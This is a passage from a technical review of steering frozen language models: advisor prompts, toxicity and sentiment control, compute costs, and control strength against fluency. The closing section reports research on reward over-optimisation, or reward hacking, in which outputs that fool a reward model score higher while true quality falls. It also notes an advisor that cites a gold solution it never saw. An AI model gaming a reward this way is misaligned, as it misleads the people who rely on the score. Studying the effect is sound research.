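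One user, Matei, wanted ten-word reviews. Before training, the advisor made up a preference for detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words on *Frankenstein*. After training, it recommended eight to ten words. The average reward with GPT-4o mini reached 0.94. In a variant where users preferred different reading levels, the reviews matched the preference 99.6% of the time, as judged by GPT-5 mini. Methods that optimise one fixed prompt barely improved on the base model.

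Asawa and colleagues made the search easier by telling the advisor to think about length. Without that hint, the reward was 0.75 after five passes through the training data and 0.94 after twenty.

With 100 users instead of five, the base model alone scored 0.62, a prompt listing everyone's preference scored 0.63, and the advisor scored 0.85. The list is a weak baseline, though, because a program that knows the preferences could look up the current user and insert only that user's preference. An advisor is more useful when nobody has written the preferences down and the developer has only a score, such as a customer rating.

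Because the advice is ordinary text, it also works on models from other companies. The advisor trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reward for review length from 0.43 to 0.84. Transfer keeps training affordable because a cheap model can answer the tens of thousands of calls that training requires.

The gain can shrink on a stronger model. Another advisor helped translate Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, into English. It raised GPT-4o mini's translation score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8.

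Training the base model directly still works better when its weights are available. When a three-billion-parameter Qwen model advised a seven-billion-parameter one on the same translation task, the score rose from 31.2 to 39.0. Training the larger model itself with reinforcement learning raised the score to 42.4.

### Advice that the base model can carry out

Advice that works for one model may be too vague or too difficult for another. *EXECTUNE* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) defines executability as the probability that the base model can follow the advice successfully, averaged over the advice the advisor tends to write. Suppose an advisor writes a simple plan 70% of the time and an elaborate plan 30% of the time, and the base model succeeds with the simple plan in 90% of cases and with the elaborate plan in 20%. Executability is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

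Lingam and colleagues prove that higher executability narrows the possible gap between the advised model and a stronger, more expensive one. But the proof assumes that whenever the base model follows the advice successfully, it answers exactly as the stronger model would. In their coding experiments, success means passing the tests, so executability is almost the same as accuracy. Their practical contribution is ExecTune, a two-stage training method.

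In the first stage, a strong model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes a strategy for each training problem. The cheaper base model then tries to solve the problem using that strategy, and if it fails, the strong model revises the strategy. The advisor then learns to imitate the strategies that worked.

The second stage uses GRPO with a more elaborate reward:

reward = S · (R + β + γJ − κ · loss)

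S is 1 if the advice has the required format and 0 otherwise, so badly formatted advice gets no reward even when the answer is correct. R is the reward for the base model's answer, and β is a small bonus for the format. J is another model's rating of the advice, which drops to zero if the advice reveals the final answer. The last term subtracts a penalty when the base model does worse with the advice than without it, which directly discourages the kind of damage seen on the tax questions.

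Lingam and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as the advisor. The base model was Claude 3.5 Haiku for GSM8K and Claude 3 Haiku for two sets of programming problems, KodCode and HumanEval.

| Method | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 70.89% | 68.69% | 73.17% |
| Untrained advisor | 73.46% | 72.56% | 79.27% |
| First stage of ExecTune only | 81.05% | 76.73% | 84.15% |
| Advisor Models | 84.61% | 79.29% | 79.88% |
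| ExecTune | 93.56% | 84.00% | 91.46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.90% | 83.33% | 84.15% |

ExecTune lifts both small Claude models above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also beats Advisor Models by 5 to 12 percentage points, most clearly on HumanEval, which none of the advisors had trained on. The untrained advisor helps here instead of doing harm, possibly because the prompt told the base model that it could ignore the advice.

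The comparison does not isolate the effect of executability, because ExecTune also learned from a much stronger model that had access to correct solutions. A fairer test would give ordinary advisor training the same first stage. The advisor's own ability also complicates the comparison, because Qwen3-1.7B solved 73.39% of the GSM8K problems by itself before any training, slightly more than the model it was advising. The results do not include a test of the trained advisor alone.

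The sample advice is not much clearer evidence. One problem asks for a function that checks whether every book on a list is on a shelf. The Advisor Models version gives a complete and correct procedure in a few sentences, although Lingam and colleagues consider such advice often generic or underspecified. ExecTune's version offers several alternatives and includes the statement that "the gold solution uses set intersection", although the advisor has never seen that solution. The advisor seems to have picked up the habit of citing a gold solution from its training examples, whose author could see the answers.

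When steering tone, whether the model can carry out the advice matters most for models without instruction tuning. These models may barely respond to any request about style, as An and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Changing the embeddings instead of the words

TIDE, the detoxification method by Saglam and Kalogerias described earlier, also acts on the input, but it adjusts the prompt's embeddings and needs no training. Each step has a fixed length, and a limit on the angle between the new and original embeddings keeps them from drifting too far. TIDE runs for at most ten rounds, and on these prompts it needed about two to three on average.

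These results are for the 1,199 difficult prompts, with three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. Perplexity comes from a larger model in the same family, so it can't be compared across models.

| Base model | Average maximum toxicity, unsteered | With TIDE | Prompts with a toxic continuation, unsteered | With TIDE | Perplexity, unsteered | With TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 | 0.156 | 63.9% | 0.3% | 4.13 | 5.53 |
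| Qwen3 4B | 0.341 | 0.144 | 29.5% | 0.3% | 4.28 | 4.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.572 | 0.184 | 61.7% | 6.0% | 3.54 | 5.21 |

On GPT-2 Large, Reward-Augmented Decoding had an average maximum toxicity of 0.209 and TIDE 0.156, at nearly the same perplexity. But those scores came from Perspective, which TIDE also uses for steering. The gap shrank when Saglam and Kalogerias regraded the same text with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, which gave Reward-Augmented Decoding 0.121 and TIDE 0.114. On Llama, the Detoxify scores were 0.127 and 0.123, respectively. TIDE kept a large lead only on Qwen, where it scored 0.091 and Reward-Augmented Decoding scored 0.237.

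Ordinary sampling makes the problem harder because the toxicity of one continuation is a poor guide to the toxicity of the next. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore averaged the toxicity of eight continuations, sampled at a temperature of 1, each time TIDE tested a change. With 25 continuations per prompt, GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.912 to 0.324 and no prompt produced a toxic continuation, but perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98.

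None of this works through a text-only API, because TIDE produces no new text to send. An advisor's changes are much cruder, but they are text that any model can read.

### The missing tests on sentiment and toxicity

No one appears to have published a test of a trained text-only controller on sentiment or toxicity with a current API model. Asawa and colleagues tested taxes, coding, translation and personal preferences, while Lingam and colleagues tested mathematics and code. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train a prompt writer for frozen models such as GPT-5, but its tasks are reasoning and tool use. *RLPrompt* includes sentiment experiments, but they used the older models RoBERTa and GPT-2.

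The closest evidence on tone comes from hand-written prompts. Sahler and Jentzsch (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer questions with one of six emotions, such as joy or disgust. For example, they asked it for the capital of France in a tone of disgust. They used a classifier to label the emotion in each answer and an F1 score to measure how well the labels matched the requested emotions.

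A plain one-line instruction scored 0.738, about the same as a version of the model fine-tuned on 96 examples, at 0.743. The best prompt, which added six human-written examples, reached 0.785, but other prompts scored as low as 0.457. An advisor could therefore improve the score through better wording, but it would have to beat the one-line instruction, which already scores close to the best prompt and needs no training.

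Toxicity looks harder to control through the prompt. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on open Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models. Prompting was better than activation steering at introducing a topic, but worse at removing toxicity when the user's prompt was designed to provoke it. The detoxifying instructions were fixed and hand-written, so a trained advisor might do better by tailoring its advice to each prompt.

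That advisor would be hard to train on the usual benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts. According to *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), the vast majority of the benchmark's prompts are unlikely to draw a toxic response from current models. Most groups of answers would then have nearly identical scores, so GRPO would either teach the advisor nothing or amplify noise. A developer would first have to collect prompts that sometimes draw toxic responses from the base model. Asawa and colleagues filtered their coding agent's training problems in a similar way, removing every bug that the unadvised model failed to fix in five attempts, which left 56 of the 100 problems.

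## What steering costs in computation and delay

Almost every controller increases the computation needed for an answer, because either a second model runs beside the base model or the base model processes more text. The exception is a learned logit bias, which only adds a stored number to each logit. For the others, the increase depends mainly on the controller's size relative to the base model and how often it runs.

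### Counting operations

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. Deng and Raffel use this rule to compare methods. They leave out the parameters that store token embeddings and estimate the rest as

N ≈ 12 · (number of layers) · (length of the hidden-state vector)²

The reward model, GPT-2 Small, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so N is about 85 million and each token takes 0.17 billion operations. Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) with k = 20 scores 20 candidates for every token of the answer, which takes 3.40 billion operations. GPT-2 Large takes 1.42 billion operations to generate a token without steering, so steering raises the total to 3.4 times that amount. LLaMA 65B takes 128.85 billion, so the same reward model adds less than 3%.

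| Method | Additional work per token | Total cost on GPT-2 Large | Total cost on LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | Two passes through GPT-2 Medium (1.21 billion operations) | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts | Two passes through GPT-2 Large (2.83 billion) | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| RAD, k = 20 | Twenty passes through GPT-2 Small (3.40 billion) | 3.4× | 1.03× |
| PPLM | One forward and one backward pass through the base model | 4.0× | 4.00× |

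PPLM is the only method here whose extra computation grows with the size of the base model, because it computes gradients through that model. The figure in its row is also too low, because Deng and Raffel count one gradient update per token, while PPLM normally makes three to ten. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so each update adds the equivalent of three forward passes. PPLM therefore needs 10 to 31 times the computation of unsteered generation.

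RAD needs more computation as the number of candidates rises. It needed 50 candidates to match DExperts at steering positive prompts towards negative text, which would make running GPT-2 Large take about seven times as much computation.

The LLaMA column understates the overhead of all the small controllers. GPT-2 models do not share LLaMA's vocabulary, so the figures for GeDi and DExperts are hypothetical. RAD did run on LLaMA with GPT-2 Small, but it steered Llama 2 7B more strongly with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with the same tokeniser. Running TinyLlama on 20 candidates per token takes about three times as many operations as running the 7-billion-parameter base model, so steered generation takes roughly four times as many operations as unsteered generation. Keeping the overhead low therefore requires a much smaller model with the same tokeniser as the base model.

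### Caching in a left-to-right reward model

These counts assume that the reward model processes only one new token per candidate. This is possible because GPT-2 reads only from left to right. The internal states it computes for "The soup was" stay the same whether the next word is "cold" or "delicious", so a program can store and reuse them for all the candidates. In a model that reads in both directions, a new last word changes the states of every earlier word, so the program has to recompute them for each candidate.

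Suppose RAD writes 20 tokens with k = 20. With caching, the reward model processes 20 candidate tokens at each of 20 steps, or 400 in all. Without caching, it processes 20 texts of one token at the first step, 20 texts of two tokens at the second, and so on:

20 · (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 20 · 210 = 4,200

A 12-token prompt adds 12 tokens to the total with caching, because the model reads it only once, and 4,800 without caching. The gap also widens as the answer gets longer. For a 200-token answer, ignoring the prompt, the totals are 4,000 tokens with caching and 402,000 without. In general, the work grows in proportion to km with caching and km² without it, where m is the number of tokens in the answer.

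### What the counts leave out

GPT-2 Small's stored states take up about 37 kilobytes of memory per token at 16 bits per number, because each of its 12 layers keeps two vectors of 768 numbers. A program that copies the states of a 1,000-token text for each of 20 candidates needs about 740 megabytes. Deng and Raffel acknowledge that tracking and copying these states reduces throughput, the number of tokens a GPU can produce per second, but they do not report measured speeds.

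*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, by Rashid, Wu and colleagues, reports timings for Llama 3.2 1B steered by reward models of the same size, with ten candidates per token. Based on the number of operations, steering should require 11 times as much computation as unsteered generation. Writing 100 summaries took 29 to 32 minutes with steering and 2 minutes without, or about 15 times as long. The minutes are rounded, so this ratio is approximate, but the operation count clearly underestimates the delay.

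### Scoring all candidates in one call

Two methods from 2024 and 2025 avoid most of this extra computation by running the reward model once per token, however many candidates there are. One is the simpler variant of RAD described earlier, which Troshin and colleagues call low-rank. In the 20-step example, its reward model processes 20 tokens instead of 400. By the same operation count, it would add 12% to GPT-2 Large's computation instead of 240%. With TinyLlama as the reward model for Llama 2 7B, the increase would be about a sixth.

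Any loss of control depends on the training and on β. The next table shows average maximum toxicity, with perplexity in brackets, for GPT-2 Large at k = 20.

| β | RAD | Low-rank, trained on comments | Low-rank, trained to imitate RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.184 (12.09) | 0.185 (12.26) | 0.212 (11.98) |
| 100 | 0.149 (12.64) | 0.143 (14.79) | 0.160 (12.67) |
| 200 | 0.115 (14.98) | 0.113 (25.31) | 0.117 (15.78) |

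The version trained on comments matches RAD at β = 50, but at β = 200 it reaches the same toxicity only at a much higher perplexity. The version that imitates RAD stays fluent but steers a little less than RAD does. At β = 100, 1.9% of its prompts led to a toxic continuation, compared with 0.5% for RAD. On Llama 2 7B at β = 50, its average maximum toxicity was also higher, at 0.181 compared with 0.162 for RAD.

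Troshin and colleagues suggest why so little is lost. The rewards in the training data form a table with a row for each unfinished text and a column for each possible next token. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to reproduce it. They found that a table of rank 767, about the highest that GPT-2 Small's vectors allow, fit the toxicity data almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below one in a million. But most of the table is empty, because few unfinished texts appear with more than one next token, and a mostly empty table is easy to fit. The result shows that this training data does not require separate scoring, but not whether toxicity in general would.

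The other single-call method is FaRMA, which Rashid and colleagues introduce alongside their timings. Its reward model returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, as a language model does. They train it partly on pairs of better and worse answers and partly on the rule that an unfinished text is worth as much as its best possible next step:

V(text so far) = max V(text so far + next token), over all next tokens

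Checking this rule with RAD's reward model would take one pass for each token in the vocabulary. FaRMA's needs a single pass.

The rule also changes which openings the controller selects. Suppose one opening leads equally often to a reward of 6 or −6, and another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding assigns them values of 0 and 4 and selects the second. FaRMA assigns them values of 6 and 4 and selects the first, which is right only if later steering can reliably reach the good ending. If the base model rarely writes that ending, the maximum of 6 overstates what the controller can achieve.

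| Summaries by Llama 3.2 1B | Reward-model calls per answer | Minutes for 100 answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
| PARGS, an earlier method by the same group | 584 | 31 | 1.56 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
| DPO, which trains the base model | 0 | 2 | 2.08 |

FaRMA is about six times as fast as the other two controllers and earns a higher reward than either. The standard errors are 0.15 to 0.19, so its lead over Controlled Decoding is clear, but its lead over PARGS is less clear. In a dialogue test with a different base model, using a reward model half the base model's size cut the time from 5 minutes to 3 but lowered the average reward from 1.80 to 1.41. Without steering, the average was 1.18. These rewards measure how well the answers match human preferences, and the method has no published results on the toxicity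 or sentiment benchmarks.

Rashid and colleagues also argue that training a reward model takes less compute than training the base model, but they measured the opposite. FaRMA's reward model for summaries took 4.7 GPU-hours to train (70 minutes on four A40 GPUs), while training the base model with DPO took 2.5 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU. The DPO run used LoRA, which reduced the compute it needed. When LoRA is an option, saving training compute is a weak reason to leave a one-billion-parameter model frozen.

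### Joining reward guidance to speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one, the draft model, write several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all of them in a single pass. It accepts each token with probability min(1, P_large/P_draft) and, at the first rejection, draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same distribution as text written by the large model alone.

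*Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (2026) estimates that one round takes 2(M + γN) operations, where M and N are the sizes of the large and draft models and γ is the number of drafted tokens. With M = 8 billion, N = 0.5 billion and γ = 4, a round takes 20 billion operations. If it produces three tokens, that is 6.7 billion per token, compared with 16 billion for the large model alone. But this formula counts the large model's operations for only one token, although the model processes all four. By the counting method used for RAD, the round takes 68 billion operations, or 23 billion per token. Speculative decoding saves time by replacing several consecutive passes through the large model with one parallel pass, but it usually increases the number of operations.

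A reward can steer generation through the draft model. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) train only the draft model on human preferences, using DPO. The ordinary acceptance rule would undo this steering because it restores the large model's own distribution. It would also reject most drafts. With a 125-million-parameter draft model and a 6.7-billion-parameter large model, acceptance fell from 33% to 8% after preference training.

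Their solution is to compare the large model's probabilities with those the draft model gave before that training. Suppose the training raised the draft model's probability for "sorry" from 0.2 to 0.4, and the large model gives the word 0.2. The ordinary rule would accept the word half the time, while the new rule always accepts it. The result approximates the steered distribution of proxy tuning without running a separate reward model during generation.

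| Llama 3 8B, answers of up to 128 tokens | Average reward | Passes through the large model | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.63 | 128 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary speculative sampling | 5.74 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Best-of-10 | 6.37 | 1,280 | 58.0 |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | 6.14 | 86 | 10.7 |

The method achieves about 70% of best-of-10's improvement in less than a fifth of the time, but it is still slower than unsteered generation. Ordinary speculative sampling is also slower than unsteered generation, even though it more than halves the number of passes through the large model. The number of passes can therefore be as poor a guide to running time as the number of operations.

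Li and colleagues report larger gains on two older OPT models, but those results look unreliable. Ordinary speculative sampling should leave the average reward unchanged, yet it lowered the reward from 3.21 to 2.00 on the smaller model and raised it from 3.13 to 3.85 on the larger one. These unexplained changes are about as large as the gains, and each result comes from a single run.

Other methods draft whole steps of a solution. In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025), a small model writes the next step and a reward function scores it. If the score is too low, the large model writes the step instead. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) found that their version of this method accepted 95% to 98% of drafted steps, so its accuracy was close to that of the small model alone.

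Their own method has the small model draft n versions of each step and adds

(1/β) · log(P_large/P_small)

to each version's reward. This favours steps that the large model would also be likely to write. The program then draws one version, with higher scores more likely, and calls the large model if the drawn version scores below a threshold. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and n = 4, a problem took about 15 seconds, compared with 21 when the large model wrote every version. That is a 28% saving over a form of best-of-n, which is itself much slower than writing a single answer. The seven-billion-parameter reward model accounted for much of the remaining time.

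These experiments cover reasoning and general helpfulness, so it is unknown how much time speculative methods would save in detoxification or sentiment control. The methods of Li and colleagues and of Geuter and colleagues both need the large model's probabilities for text that another model wrote, which in practice limits them to models whose weights are available.

### What an API user pays for

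Someone who steers a model through an API pays for tokens and waits for each request to finish. For example, an advisor might write 100 tokens of advice for a 200-token prompt with a 500-token answer.

| Method | Requests | Tokens the base model reads | Tokens it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1 | 200 | 500 |
| Weighted decoding | 500 | 224,750 | 500 |
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Advisor | 1 | 300 | 500 |
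| Advisor that comments on a draft | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Weighted decoding is by far the slowest method through an API, because the program must resend the prompt and the unfinished answer for every token. At a fifth of a second per request, a 500-token answer takes 100 seconds. A discount for repeated input would lower the bill but not the number of requests. RAD's 3% overhead on LLaMA 65B therefore applies only when the controller and the base model run on the same machines.

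Best-of-8 uses eight times as much computation as generating a single answer, plus eight calls to the scorer. The program can send the requests at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest answer and its score. Rejection sampling usually needs fewer answers but requests them one after another, so the user sometimes has to wait for several.

An advisor adds one call to a small model and a slightly longer prompt, and the user has to wait for the advice before the answer begins. If the advisor comments on a draft, as it did for tax questions in Asawa and colleagues' work, the base model writes twice as much. But good advice can also save money. Their coding agent received advice every five steps, which took about three short calls to a small model per bug, and it needed nearly five fewer steps per bug.

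The larger expense is training. Asawa and colleagues estimate that 200 examples, 20 passes through the data and groups of eight pieces of advice would require

200 · 20 · 8 = 32,000

calls to the base model. They put the cost with a frontier model at thousands of dollars, which implies at least three cents per call. Training with a cheap model avoids most of this expense, and a good starting prompt helps too. In the review-length experiment, which had 450 training examples, the hint about length saved 15 of 20 passes through the data. With groups of eight, that is 54,000 of 72,000 calls.

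Best-of-8 needs no such training but makes seven extra calls for every answer. After about 4,600 answers, it has made as many extra calls as training the advisor took. If an advisor improves answers as much as best-of-8 does, it makes more sense for a busy service than for a job of a few hundred answers.

### Access, training and running costs

In the table below, k is the number of candidate tokens and n is the number of complete answers. If the base model is remote, any method that needs next-token probabilities must also make one request per token.

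| Controller | Access needed to generate text | Training | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, DExperts | Next-token probabilities | Fine-tune one or two small models on labelled text | Two small-model passes per token |
| RAD | Next-token probabilities | Fine-tune GPT-2 Small on two million comments, five times over | k small-model passes per token |
| Low-rank RAD, FaRMA | Next-token probabilities | Similar to RAD; 4.7 GPU-hours for FaRMA on summaries | One reward-model pass per token |
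| Controlled Decoding, token by token | Next-token probabilities | Sample and score replies from the base model, then train a scorer | Up to k scorer passes per token |
| Controlled Decoding, in blocks | Text, and the ability to continue a partial reply | The same | Several versions of every block |
| Policy adapter | Next-token probabilities | Reinforcement learning, 18,000 steps for detoxification | One adapter pass per token |
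| Learned logit bias | A logit bias setting | Sample and score replies with log-probabilities; no gradients | Almost none |
| Best-of-n | Text | None if a scorer exists | n − 1 further answers and n scores |
| Advisor | Text | Reinforcement learning, for example with 32,000 base-model calls | One small-model call and a longer prompt |

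## Control strength against fluency

Raising a controller's strength makes the text less toxic or more positive, but past some point the text also becomes less fluent, less varied or less relevant to the prompt. The most detailed figures on this trade-off are for Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD), which Deng and Raffel tested at many combinations of β, the control strength, and k, the number of candidate tokens.

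### Why stronger control makes text less predictable

A controller works by choosing tokens that the base model would choose less often. KL divergence measures how far it has gone. In the earlier example, the base model continues "The soup was" with "cold" 67% of the time, "delicious" 24% and "warm" 9%, and RAD steers towards a positive tone. If the base model also measures the perplexity of the steered text, then

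log(perplexity) = entropy + KL divergence

Entropy measures how varied the steered choices are, and it is zero when the controller always picks the same word.

| β | Entropy | KL divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.15 | 4.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.41 | 4.1 |

Perplexity rises at first because "delicious" is less likely than "cold". It falls again in the last row, even though control is strongest there, because the output is now always "delicious". Low perplexity can therefore mean either that the controller has barely changed the text or that it has removed all variety.

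Researchers usually measure perplexity with a separate model such as GPT-2 XL, so the equation holds only approximately. The same effect still appears in practice. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) reports it for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of generating text from left to right. Weak steering towards a sentiment lowered perplexity from 84 to 31. At the strongest setting, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum, depending on the task.

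### The toxicity results for RAD

The next table covers GPT-2 Large on the standard non-toxic prompts.

| β | Average maximum toxicity, k = 20 | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Average maximum toxicity, k = 50 | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 12.54 | 0.81 | 0.267 | 16.86 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.232 | 12.57 | 0.81 | 0.233 | 17.04 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.211 | 12.69 | 0.81 | 0.210 | 17.27 | 0.84 |
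| 50 | 0.183 | 13.06 | 0.81 | 0.183 | 17.62 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 13.70 | 0.81 | 0.146 | 18.97 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 15.93 | 0.79 | 0.112 | 23.63 | 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 19.97 | 0.76 | 0.099 | 32.84 | 0.79 |

The first reductions in toxicity raise perplexity only slightly. With 20 candidates, increasing β from 10 to 50 cuts average maximum toxicity by 31% and raises perplexity by 4%. Increasing β from 200 to 300 cuts toxicity by only another 0.015 and raises perplexity by 25%. Per unit of toxicity removed, perplexity rises about 40 times as much between 200 and 300 as between 10 and 50.

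One likely reason is that a high β amplifies the reward model's mistakes. At β = 10, a difference of 0.01 between two tokens' toxicity scores changes the odds between them by about 10%. At β = 300, it changes the odds by a factor of 20. The reward model is probably not accurate enough for many of these small differences to be meaningful, so RAD may replace a natural word with an odd one that is no less toxic.

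Choosing from 50 candidates instead of 20 removes almost no additional toxicity at any β. It raises perplexity by 34% at β = 10 and by 64% at β = 300, because the longer list contains less likely words and strong control selects them more often. The text also becomes slightly more varied.

Strong control reduces fluency more on LLaMA than on GPT-2 Large. At β = 500, RAD lowers LLaMA 7B's average maximum toxicity to 0.125, but perplexity rises to 29.97 and distinct-2 falls to 0.69. GPT-2 Large reaches a lower toxicity than this at a perplexity of 15.93. The larger LLaMA models give almost the same results as the 7B model.

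### Why reversing sentiment costs more

When RAD steers negative prompts towards positive text, perplexity rises much sooner. The perplexities below also include neutral prompts.

| β | Positive rate on negative prompts, k = 20 | Perplexity | Positive rate on negative prompts, k = 50 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 12.86 | 22% | 17.98 |
| 20 | 35% | 14.60 | 42% | 21.02 |
| 30 | 44% | 16.70 | 52% | 25.02 |
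| 40 | 48% | 19.23 | 58% | 28.99 |
| 50 | 51% | 21.77 | 62% | 33.97 |
| 60 | 53% | 25.06 | 64% | 39.23 |

With 20 candidates, perplexity doubles between β = 10 and β = 60, and almost half of the continuations are still negative.

The two tasks start from very different places. On most of the non-toxic prompts, the controller only has to prevent an occasional lapse, but Liu and colleagues chose the negative prompts because GPT-2 Large never continued them positively. Suppose that 5% of the continuations of an ordinary prompt are toxic and 1% of the continuations of a negative prompt are positive. Removing all the toxic text takes a KL divergence of at least −log 0.95 = 0.05. Making half of the continuations positive takes at least

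0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) = 1.61

or about 30 times as much.

Avoiding toxicity also affects fewer words than reversing the tone of a sentence. An insult is often a single word with many harmless alternatives, and most candidate tokens have nearly the same toxicity score, so RAD leaves their odds almost unchanged. To reverse the tone, the controller has to steer the model toward saying something good about a subject that the prompt has already described as bad, which affects most of the words that follow.

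But the difficulty of the task explains only part of the rise in perplexity. Spread over 20 tokens, a KL divergence of 1.61 would raise perplexity by only about 8% if the text stayed equally varied. RAD's perplexity rises by 69% between β = 10 and β = 50, where the positive rate passes 50%. This rough comparison suggests that RAD steers inefficiently. It favours positive words at every token, even after the sentence has turned positive.

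A longer list of candidates is useful here, although it had only drawbacks in detoxification. RAD makes about half of the continuations positive at a perplexity of 25 with either k = 20 and β = 60 or k = 50 and β = 30, but the second setting gives more varied text, with a distinct-2 of 0.81 instead of 0.73. The longer list also helps when steering positive prompts towards negative text, where k = 50 and β = 20 works as well as k = 20 and β = 60, at a perplexity of 22.54 instead of 25.51.

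### Repetition and changes of subject

Strong control can also cause mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning to a few safe continuations. Yidou-Weng and colleagues suspect this when a method has both lower perplexity and lower diversity than the base model. In their comparison, DPO-trained GPT-2 Large is lower on both, and they interpret its low perplexity as a sign of mode collapse rather than better writing.

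*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* includes a more extreme case. CARDS, a method that resamples text until its reward passes a threshold, raised the average reward on a dialogue task from 1.18 without steering to 1.92. But when Rashid and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt, the answers' wording overlapped more with CARDS (0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1) than without steering (0.29).

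A high reward also does not guarantee that an answer stays on topic. In one of the same paper's sample outputs, a user asks for a guide to being morally good. The CARDS response is a question about what the user means by "our", followed by the start of a description of an HIV protein.

Deng and Raffel's samples show milder drift. Steered towards positive text, GeDi continues the prompt "Meanwhile the iron and lead" with a party at which "our new friends danced, jests were merrily spiced". Steered towards negative text, it turns to the contents of vaccines. RAD, with k = 50 and β = 30, writes about industry in both directions, and its negative version begins "shortages have only been getting worse". One prompt is weak evidence, but it illustrates a gap in the metrics, because text can change the subject and still use a normal variety of words. Over the whole test of positive steering, GeDi's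 distinct-2 was 0.80 and RAD's was 0.81.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want. As control gets stronger, the controller increasingly selects texts that the reward model overrates, and eventually the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

The standard early study is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the imitations. As the KL divergence from the original model grew, the gold score rose and then declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, the curve is

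gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). Since KL divergence is d², the peak comes at about 14% of the KL divergence at which the gain returns to zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The constants a and b are hard to know in advance. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

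These studies trained the language model, but selection among a frozen model's answers has the same problem. Suppose the worst-scoring half of a model's answers are bad, the next 45% are good, and the top-scoring 5% are bad answers that fool the reward model. Best-of-n returns a good answer with probability

0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ

This is 45% for a single answer, peaks at 75% for n = 4, and falls to 44% for n = 16 and 4% for n = 64. The average reward keeps rising as n increases.

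Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as control gets stronger. It may rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the strength at the peak the hacking threshold. In experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, some of the reward models they trained produced such a peak. Others matched the gold model so poorly that the best choice was not to steer at all.

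Newer models also lose quality when steered strongly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, steered Qwen3 8B with ARGS, which scores candidate tokens much as RAD does but uses a reward model meant for complete answers. Quality did not fall at their lowest strength, but at higher strengths GPT-4 rated the steered answer at least as good as the unsteered one in fewer than 40% of comparisons, even as the average reward kept rising. Capping the reward for each token lowered the reward score and raised GPT-4's ratings at these strengths. With the tightest cap, reward hacking did not occur.

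GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, so results on questions with known answers are more convincing. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tested best-of-n on MMLU-Pro exam questions with Llama 3.1 8B. As n increased to 48, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then declined.

Reward models often disagree about which answer is best, which helps explain these failures. Wang, Lin and colleagues had three reward models rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM's top answer matched that of the second model on only 20% of prompts and that of the third on 36%, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

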